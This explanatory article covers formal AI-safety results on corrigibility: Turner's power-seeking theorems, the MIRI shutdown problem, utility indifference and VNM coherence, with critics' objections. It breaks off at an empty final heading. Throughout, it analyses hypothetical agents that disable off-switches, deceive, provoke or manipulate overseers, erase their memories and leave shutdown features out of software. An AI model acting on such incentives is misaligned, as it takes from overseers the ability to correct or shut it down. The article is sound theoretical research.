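# Alex Turner's formal results on corrigibility, power-seeking and VNM coherence

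## Why would an agent with consistent goals resist correction?

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people shut it down or change it, without trying to prevent or bring about the correction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the term in 2014 and have argued since then that corrigibility is hard to reconcile with the coherent pursuit of a goal. Alex Turner later formalized parts of that argument in small mathematical models.

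### An agent with an off-switch

For example, a robot on a grid might earn a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell four steps away, and nothing otherwise. Its operators have an off-switch, which they will press at the second step with probability p. A tile next to the starting cell disables the switch, but stepping on it first lengthens the trip from four steps to six. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, not on the switch.

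This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns it a reward based on where it goes. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A state here would record the robot's cell, the time, whether the switch works and whether the robot is still running. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more expected reward.

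The model also has a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Heading straight for the goal is worth (1 − p)γ⁴, because the robot arrives only if nobody presses the switch. Disabling the switch first is worth γ⁶, so the robot does better by disabling it whenever p is greater than 1 − γ². At γ = 0.9, the robot disables the switch if the chance of shutdown exceeds 19%, and at γ = 0.99, it does so if the chance exceeds about 2%.

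So the robot resists because it gets no reward while it is off, and this requires neither fear of death nor ill will. The resistance depends on the reward, though. If the same robot were rewarded for being off, it would leave the switch alone or look for a way to press it.

Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their utility functions unless their designers counteract the tendency. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). According to this thesis, some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation and "goal-content integrity", which means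 keeping one's present goals. The thesis is informal because neither author defined a set of possible goals or worked out what share of them counts as "a wide range".

### What "consistent" means

The standard account of consistent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of reaching the goal and a 30% chance of shutdown. Four axioms, usually called the VNM axioms, constrain an agent's preferences among them:

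1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after both are diluted with the same chance of some third lottery C.

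An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose reaching the goal has utility 1 and shutdown has utility 0. If the robot is indifferent between a second-best cell for certain and a 60% chance of the goal with a 40% chance of shutdown, the second-best cell has utility 0.6. The zero point and scale are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

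In an MDP, each policy yields a lottery over possible trajectories. An agent with an optimal policy is VNM-coherent in the sense that it picks the lottery with the highest expected return.

An agent that most prefers being off can satisfy all of the theorem's axioms. The axioms also do not specify whether an "outcome" is the final state or the whole history that led to it, and much of the later dispute over Turner's post depends on that choice. As the forum post *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the theorem does not show that agents who break the axioms end up worse off by their own standards, although people often say it does. That conclusion needs a separate "money-pump" argument, in which a series of trades leaves the agent worse off in some respect and better off in none. The same post stresses that such arguments rest on substantive assumptions, which one may reject.

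Consistency alone gives an agent no reason to resist being shut down. A consistent agent has a reason to resist when it can serve its goal better by staying on.

### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong tried to write a utility function that would remove an agent's reason to resist correction. They were concerned about resistance to changes of goal as well as to shutdown. If an agent maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, it has a reason to stop them from fixing the mistake, because the fix scores badly according to U. It may also have a reason to hide the mistake.

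Soares and colleagues reject two quick remedies. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In their deliberately crude example, an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being turned off to stop it from drugging people. The second is to penalize deception. The agent would then search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, and Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never runs that search.

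Their formal model has three steps. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which may be flawed, and a shutdown function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
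3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The problem is that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Rescaling U_S makes no difference to an agent that has only U_S, but combining it with U_N requires choosing how much utility shutting down gives relative to U_N.

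A hypothetical example shows how narrow the range of safe shutdown payoffs can be. Suppose an agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the chance of a press is 50%. Deceiving the programmers lowers that value to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If shutdown is worth 0, honesty is worth 5 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Deception remains the better choice until shutdown is worth 7.75. The agent could also provoke the programmers, which lowers the value of its action to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90%. Provocation becomes the better choice once shutdown is worth more than 10.25. The agent therefore leaves the button alone only when shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If either form of manipulation lowers the action's value by only 0.1, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

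Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both halves and note that setting the payoff equal to the best result available without a press, here 10, fixes this simple case. The fix fails if the agent's prospects later change. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a setback, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

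What the agent needs is a payment that keeps adjusting. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had sketched the idea for an AI watched over by a person with a finger on a detonator: an AI indifferent to the explosion has no motive to seize the detonator. In the three-step model, the agent receives a correction on top of U_S whenever someone presses the button:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

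Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E denotes expected value. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so its expected utility is the same with or without a press. This agent shuts down on command, and it will not give up any expected U_N to change the odds of a press.

It fails in other ways. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which lowers U_N. Leaving the feature out makes the outcome worse if the button is pressed, but the correction fully offsets that loss. The agent therefore leaves it out, however dangerous the machines are, which violates the fourth demand.

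The second failure comes from the phrase "no press" in the formula. Let U_N pay 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the only cases without a press are those with heads, and its expected utility becomes 10, so it builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but the agent has arranged to be shut down whenever it lands tails. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

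Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might repair the coin-toss failure. They were less hopeful about indifference itself, because the refund is central to how it works. They offer no impossibility proof and claim only that perhaps no simple combination of the two functions will work. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the results as straightforward consequences of maximizing expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own detriment. By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a construction that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance.

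### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Yudkowsky thinks the failures to find a formula reflect something about planning itself. In an online chat in early September 2021, which MIRI (2021) published on November 11 as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he listed reasons why corrigibility taught to weak systems would not carry over to much more capable ones. The hardest to explain, he wrote, was that corrigibility is "anti-natural" in a sense that makes it "incredibly hard to, eg, exhibit any coherent planning behavior" (a "consistent utility function") in which the agent accepts being switched off by other people but has no incentive to trick or pressure them into doing it. Turner quoted this remark at the start of the 2021 post.

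The two conditions are the second and third demands of the 2015 paper, and the claim is that they are in tension in any coherent planner. Yudkowsky offered no proof in the chat, but said that, as far as he knew, every attempt to solve the shutdown problem had failed. "Incredibly hard" also does not mean "impossible", since he allowed in the same conversation that a superhuman protein engineer could in principle be corrigible enough not to want to improve itself.

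MIRI restated the claim in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* keeps the word "anti-natural" but explains it differently. On this account, solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle. The same thinking that finds a clever technical solution also finds a way past the safeguard. Trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible would therefore probably break at least one of those properties.

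That claim is about how capable minds work, so a theorem about utility functions can provide only indirect evidence for or against it. The 2021 wording is easier to test mathematically.

A companion piece, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, explains the 2015 problem using a button that switches an agent from one utility function to another. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, reposted both texts for discussion. The reposted text describes MIRI workshops that brought in mathematicians, including a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and produced no really good ideas. It also acknowledges that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into fields such as string theory. MIRI argues that difficulties in toy models suggest difficulties in real systems. A few workshops seem fairly weak evidence for that, and one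 commenter on the repost criticized the models themselves, arguing that the VNM axioms don't describe humans, states or language models well.

Turner took up these questions as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), written with coauthors, replaces Bostrom's "wide range" of goals with a count over reward functions. "Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent" (2021) tests Yudkowsky's remark against VNM coherence in a small MDP. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) formalizes low impact by penalizing an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals.

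## Why do most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied what the optimal policies for an environment have in common as its rewards vary. The theorems below come from the version they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

In their running example, an agent can move in three directions. Going up shuts it down permanently. Going right takes it through a corridor to a room with two states, and it can stay in either one or move between them. Going left leads to a similar room, but the agent can stay in only one of the two states and must return to it immediately after visiting the other.

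### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over many reward functions, the best return the agent could get from a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it starts in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

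Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. At the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the expected value of one draw, 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, so its POWER is the expected value of the larger of two draws, 2/3. The left-hand room falls in between. Let a be the reward of the state where the agent can stay, and b the reward of the other. Starting from the state where it can stay, an optimal agent collects the larger of a and b on every odd step and a on every even step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

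These figures hold only for that distribution. If the shutdown state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

### Counting permutations

To avoid depending on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained from it by swapping which states get which rewards. For example, a household robot might have three possible end states: shut down, parked in the kitchen or parked in the garden. If the rewards are 3, 1 and 0 in some order, the orbit has six members:

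| Shutdown | Kitchen | Garden | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Garden |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Garden |

Shutdown is best for two of the six reward functions in the orbit. Turner and colleagues compare this kind of count to a vote, with one vote per member of the orbit. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as the reverse inequality does. Members for which the two sides are equal aren't counted. An even split is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary use. The same definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, with the states permuted in the same way.

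The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best end state, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different reward functions never become the same one. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favors staying on, and those favoring shutdown can't outnumber the others in any orbit. This argument works only if the states on the shutdown side can be swapped with states available by staying on, and the theorems' conditions specify when they can.

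### The theorems

An "option" in these theorems is a visit distribution, which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns the second set into a subset of the first. Some options, such as alternating forever between the two states of the right-hand room, are not uniquely optimal for any reward function and can often be ignored in the theorems.

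By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate.

According to Proposition 6.9, if the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left, going right tends to lead to more POWER, provided that the agent can't get back to the fork after going left. Going right also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right at the fork, or by taking an equivalent action. Both conditions hold in the example, again at every discount rate.

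The proposition doesn't apply to the choice between going right and shutting down, because shutdown begins on the next step, whereas the agent must pass through a corridor to reach the room, and no relabeling of states removes that delay. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that these propositions require as hard to satisfy. They analyze shutdown for agents that maximize average reward per step, the limiting case as γ approaches 1, in which rewards collected along the way no longer count.

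Theorem 6.13 concerns the long-run patterns such an agent can settle into, like staying in one state or cycling between two. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and the patterns in these sets share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set contains a best pattern at least as often as the smaller one does.

Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, considers a state in which the agent can stay forever and assumes that it could also stay forever in some other state. For most reward functions, ending up elsewhere is then average-optimal at least as often as ending up in the given state. If there is a third such state, ending up elsewhere is average-optimal strictly more often in at least some orbits. An agent may pass through an ordinary state of this kind on its way to another, but it can't leave shutdown,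 so avoiding shutdown as a final state means never entering it.

Pac-Man is the larger example. Turner and colleagues keep the game's dynamics but discard its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state. A ghost is about to catch the player, who would die by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going in other directions. By corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left. The player may still do best by dying later, because each game-over screen shows the final configuration, so a later death leads to a different end state. An agent could likewise avoid shutdown today because it does better by shutting down next week, and its operators would still have failed to correct it when they wanted to.

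### From reward functions to agents

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward. POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also seeks it at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result about optimality to future work.

Turner and his coauthors conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their models have only one decision-maker, and they say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking would disempower anyone else.

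The action that gives more POWER can also be the one less likely to be optimal. In a small environment from the paper's appendix, going north keeps three lasting outcomes within reach and gives a POWER of 3/4, while going northeast keeps only two of them and gives 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards, northeast is optimal two thirds of the time, because the best of the three outcomes is usually one of the two that lie northeast, and going north is then a detour. POWER reflects how good the best reachable outcome is on average, so it doesn't measure how often a route is the best way to get there.

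A bigger problem is that the count weights every permutation equally, and nobody chooses reward functions that way. The result for most reward functions may therefore not carry over to the agents people are likely to build. A designer who wants the household robot to shut down can write a 3 in the first column, and the four rows that favor the kitchen or garden don't make this any harder. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorems don't address how hard it is to specify rewards.

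Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point. Most permutations of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would have it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. The number of permutations that favor avoiding shutdown matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values, and the theorems don't model training. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person who values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts greatly raises the share of permutations that favor a crime, but it does little to change the chance that this person commits one.

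This seems correct, but it assumes that training gets an agent's values roughly right, which many alignment researchers doubt. Their doubt has to rest on evidence about training, because a count of reward functions is not evidence about how training turns out.

Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the model's single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, proposition 6.9 implies that going there tends to be optimal. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy fix. A sophisticated agent might instead recognize that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depends on that number.

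Turner had earlier argued that the environment and the agent's architecture fix the state model, so nobody is free to choose it. For example, if a robot's reward depends on its camera image, and the image is black after shutdown, then shutdown is one state however anyone draws the diagram. This rules out a Dreamland that exists only on paper, but not a real one that designers build and fill with varied images. Whether a trained agent would go there depends again on whether permuted rewards represent likely agents.

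Thorstad also objects that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be harmless, such as saving the whales. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean toward keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

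Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses for agents with random utilities over outcomes. But without further information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney therefore expects the idea to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

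### Agents that aren't optimal

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to assuming that agents act optimally in a forum exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that an optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite compute. It would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about agents that have to learn. Ngo also thought that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form goals.

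Turner answered that one can start with an idealized model, as physicists do, and then add the differences that matter. Turner also argued that since people can see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, a reasonably intelligent agent should see it too. Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding that Ngo had been right, and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made the work much less impactful. Turner still thought the theorems offered interesting insight into utility functions that an agent represents internally and plans with, as opposed to the reward function that trains it.

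The main theorems of the 2021 paper assume optimal policies, but an appendix defines a version of POWER for limited agents, based on the best policy the agent knows about. Some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. By the appendix's measure, a state with two outcomes that are easy to find can have more POWER than a state with three, if finding two of those three takes one exact action out of an astronomical number.

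Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n permutations do this without ever producing the same parameter twice, each orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that make B more likely as parameters that make A more likely.

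For the household robot, A is shutdown and B is the kitchen and the garden. Swapping shutdown's reward with the kitchen's or with the garden's gives two suitable permutations, so n is 2. This matches the table, where avoiding shutdown is optimal in four rows and shutting down is optimal in two.

The fork has three states besides shutdown in which the agent can stay forever, one on the left and two on the right. The 2021 theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half the reward functions in every orbit. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the three states raises this minimum to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately average-optimal. Thorstad's point about blackmail and murder also applies to these larger counts.

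The theorem covers many ways of making decisions. A robot that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility also shuts down in only two of the six cases. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that reach some threshold, has a weaker tendency to stay on. With a threshold of 1, shutdown is acceptable in four of the six cases, and in each of them the robot picks it half the time. In the other two cases, it always stays on. Even a robot that picks an end state at random satisfies the theorem, because two of the three end states involve staying on, although such a robot hardly seeks power in the ordinary sense.

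Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. They assume the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If the weights are positive, swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three permutations, so a reward-maximizing player leaves the first room for at least three quarters of the reward functions in each orbit. This partly answers the objection that permutations are unrealistic, because a designer could easily value swords above keys, whereas a reward function that assigns arbitrary numbers to game screens would look like noise.

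The weights matter only if the learning algorithm explores well. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never gets the first key, so changing the weights makes no difference to what it learns. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli inferred DQN's failure from published scores and trained no agents of their own. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

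The tendency to avoid shutdown appears when changing the agent's goal can also change its choice about shutdown. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that picks the same outcome whatever its parameter is. An agent that accepted shutdown under every goal would follow such a rule when choosing whether to accept shutdown, so the theorem doesn't exclude corrigible agents.

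## Can an agent with coherent preferences accept any correction?

Accepting shutdown is only part of corrigibility. People may also want to redirect an agent, and they won't know in advance which redirection they will need. In his 2021 post on Yudkowsky's remark, Turner therefore asks whether one agent can accept many different corrections and still pursue a goal of its own.

### Red states and blue states

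The agent in the post plans over ten time steps and receives a reward only for the state it occupies at the last one. There are three places, A, B and C, and it starts at B. Its first choice is whether to disable the mechanism that lets people correct it. If it does, it enters a red copy of the three places and moves freely until the end. If it does anything else, people correct it and it enters a blue copy, where its own choices no longer matter because a new policy takes it to a place they choose, say A.

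The agent is weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the mechanism alone. It is strictly corrigible if all of its optimal policies do. For a correction to A, this gives two inequalities:

- Weakly corrigible: R(blue A) ≥ max{R(red A), R(red B), R(red C)}
- Strictly corrigible: R(blue A) > max{R(red A), R(red B), R(red C)}

The left side is what the agent gets by accepting the correction. The right side is the best it can get by disabling the mechanism, since it has time to reach any red state.

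If the reward depends only on the letter, the agent is weakly corrigible to A exactly when no other letter has a higher reward. If the three rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each letter is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance is 1/3. With n letters it is 1/n. If the reward can also depend on color, blue A's reward has to be at least as high as those of three red states, and the chance falls to 1/4, or 1/(n + 1) in general.

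Turner derives these figures from orbit counts and states them for the permutations of every reward function. That claim is slightly too strong in the letter-only case, because rewards can tie. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, A ties for best in four of the six permutations.

Even the third that accepts the correction isn't very corrigible. As Turner noted in a later edit, such an agent accepts a correction to A only because A was already optimal for it, so it learns nothing from the correction. The model also assumes that people choose the correction without regard to what the agent does. If the agent can influence their choice, it has less reason to avoid correction, because some available correction may suit its original goal. But it then has a reason to manipulate people into choosing that one.

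### The proof

Turner wants an agent that would accept a correction to A, B or C, whichever people choose. If the reward depends only on the letter, the argument takes two steps.

1. Strict corrigibility to any letter X requires R(X) > max{R(A), R(B), R(C)}. But X is one of those three letters, so the maximum is at least R(X), which is a contradiction. An agent that disables the mechanism can always walk to X by itself, so disabling never costs it anything.
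2. Weak corrigibility to all three letters requires each of R(A), R(B) and R(C) to be at least as large as the maximum. All three must therefore be equal. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, including the policy of disabling the mechanism, and the agent has no goal left to pursue.

A designer could settle for weak corrigibility to both A and B by giving them the same reward and C a lower one. But the tie has to be exact, and Turner thought this an unnatural way to represent uncertainty about which of the two is right. According to the post, rewarding the agent's last action as well as its last state doesn't help either.

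Color-dependent reward seems to solve the problem. If the three blue states are worth 11, 12 and 13, and the three red ones 1, 2 and 3, the agent is strictly corrigible to every letter, since the worst correction gives it 11 and disabling correction gives it at most 3.

The same agent could instead be in a world where people don't plan to correct it, but where it can manipulate them into doing so. It would manipulate them, because that gets it at least 11, while leaving them alone leads to an uncorrected state worth at most 3. The same failure occurs in the 2015 shutdown problem when the utility of shutting down is too high.

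Wanting the right behavior in both worlds is incoherent, although wanting it in either world alone is coherent. A VNM-coherent preference ordering over final-state lotteries ranks the endings the same way whatever moves the world allows. The agent must prefer corrected endings to uncorrected ones to be strictly corrigible in the first world, but it needs the reverse preference to have a strict reason not to manipulate anyone in the second. No utility function over final states can meet both requirements. The ordering can permit both behaviors only if it ranks every corrected ending exactly as highly as the best uncorrected one, and then the agent has no reason to avoid disabling the mechanism or manipulating people.

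One reader suggested a stronger title that would say corrigibility is never VNM-coherent in MDPs except in trivial cases. Turner replied that the proof covers only this MDP, with reward at a single time step, and that a more general result might be provable.

### States and histories

In a companion post, Turner extends the orbit counts from utility functions to preferences. Relabeling the outcomes in a VNM-coherent ordering gives another coherent ordering, and relabeling its utility function in the same way gives a function that represents the new ordering. The orbits of the ordering and the utility function therefore match one to one, so the counts for reward functions, such as the household robot's, also hold for preference orderings.

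Turner concluded that where the power-seeking theorems apply, VNM coherence is some evidence that an agent prefers to stay on and keep its options open. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations also applies here.

The result no longer holds if the outcomes are action-observation histories, which record everything the agent did and saw. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world chooses three times between "disable" and "wait". Four of the eight possible histories start with "disable". A utility function over histories can assign any number to each of the eight, so across an orbit "disable" is the best first action as often as "wait" is. This holds even if the agent's later choices have no effect after people correct it, because the histories still record different actions. Counting final letters instead of histories favors disabling, because disabling allows three final letters and accepting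 correction allows only one.

Any fixed sequence of behavior is also coherent in this sense, because it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history it produces and 0 to all others. Turner therefore noted that we can't predict whether an agent will resist correction just from knowing that it has coherent preferences over histories.

### Objections to the proof

Koen Holtman, who had published designs for corrigible agents, objected that the proof works only if an "outcome" is the final state. If the outcome is the whole trajectory, a designer can write a utility function that distinguishes corrigible from incorrigible behavior, even when both lead to the same final state.

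Turner had given an example of such a function, crediting the idea to a member of an online research chat. The function assigns zero reward to any history in which the agent disables the correction mechanism, and otherwise a positive reward that depends on the final state. If final states A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, an agent facing correction to C gets 1 by accepting and 0 by disabling the mechanism, so it accepts. The agent gets no bonus for being corrected, so it has no general reason to cause a correction.

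Turner called this "hacky" because it picks out the bad action and forbids it. That is easy in a diagram with one arrow marked "disable", but a real agent could get around its overseers in countless ways, and the designer would have to describe all of them. The function also doesn't deter manipulation. If people were about to send this agent to C, it would gain by persuading them to send it to A instead. Soares and colleagues had made a similar complaint about penalties for deception.

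Holtman drew the opposite lesson, that Turner had shown such prohibitions might be necessary. On this view, corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, so a ranking of final states can't capture it. This reading of the theorem seems right, but the list of forbidden methods is still just as hard to write.

Another commenter offered a version of Armstrong's utility indifference. It adds a third color, black, for states in which nobody has corrected the agent and the agent hasn't disabled anything. If the agent could get at most 10 in the black states under its original reward, and at most 4 after correction under its new one, it receives an extra reward of 6 at the moment of correction, so it expects 10 either way. Red states are worth less. This agent has no reason to disable the mechanism or to seek correction, which seems to be what Turner wanted.

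Turner replied that manipulation is still weakly optimal for such an agent, which doesn't fit the spirit of strict corrigibility. The commenter had already found an example of this. Suppose people are going to correct the agent at the second step anyway. The agent could instead manipulate them into it at the first step and then erase their memory of the manipulation. Both courses end in exactly the same state, so any utility function over final states must assign them the same value, and the agent is indifferent between them, whereas a corrigible agent would choose not to manipulate people. In some ways this is a cleaner argument than the one in the post, because it holds for any choice of colors.

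Another suggestion in the comments was that even a whole history can't show whether people control an agent, because control depends on what the agent *would* have done if they had given a different signal. A utility function over policies could take this into account. But such functions are so general that they can rationalize any policy, and nobody in the discussion found the right way to restrict them.

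### What "coherence" has to mean

Holtman also thought Turner had formalized the wrong notion of coherence. The VNM axioms constrain behavior only weakly, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to mean a property that nearly always creates an incentive for self-preservation. Holtman later added that MIRI often connects coherence with immunity to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

Holtman's own design gives up a different kind of coherence, because the agent plans with a deliberately false model of its own hardware, in which the stop button does nothing. It therefore has no reason to protect the button or prevent people from pressing it. One reader doubted that this could last in a generally capable system that examines itself. Holtman answered that designers can choose whether an agent uses its ability to model itself. Turner wanted to see the method applied to the three-letter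 model, but Holtman said that the diagram would first have to separate the agent's location from the policy loaded into it.

If coherence means avoiding sure losses, the argument needs a reason why such an agent must satisfy the VNM axioms. Thornley denies that it must satisfy one of them, completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent instead has a gap in its preferences. It could lose the dollar by swapping the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This rule never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee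 the trades.

In Turner's model, an agent with complete preferences can accept correction only if it values corrected endings exactly as much as the best uncorrected one, and any small change breaks that equality. An agent with a gap between corrected and uncorrected endings doesn't need them to be equal, and it can still prefer A to B and B to C within each color. But the gap only permits the agent to accept correction. What it does when neither option is better depends on its decision rule, and one participant in a 2025 discussion of the idea pointed out that only some rules would make it accept shutdown.

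AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments can't change an agent by themselves but can point to incentives for it to reform its own incoherent preferences. This is plausible for an agent that keeps losing things it values, but less plausible for one that follows Thornley's rule, since that agent loses nothing.

In the 2025 discussion that followed the repost of MIRI's texts on corrigibility, Jan Kulveit argued that the VNM axioms describe real agents badly. Kulveit pointed out that evolution has optimized animals for a very long time without making them look like VNM agents. Part of the reason must be that computation uses energy, which the axioms ignore. Kulveit preferred theories of bounded rationality that account for this energy use. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that VNM is the best theory available,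 and that nobody discards Newton's predictions because his theory has holes. Kulveit compared VNM to the classical theory of heat radiation, which works in some domains and predicts infinite energy in others.

Other critics of MIRI didn't blame the axioms. One thought the errors came from how MIRI uses assumptions about goals, and had never seen a convincing case that being willing to lose money in a series of trades would make a capable model corrigible. This diagnosis seems better, because Turner's history-based function satisfies every VNM axiom and still makes the agent accept all three corrections. The conflict comes from the added assumption that the agent cares only about final outcomes.

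MIRI's claim then depends on whether capable agents will mostly have goals of that kind. One argument that they will is that people build intelligent agents because they know what outcome they want but not how to get there. But people who want an outcome usually also have views about which methods are acceptable, and Turner's proof doesn't rule out agents having such views too.

### Is reward the goal?

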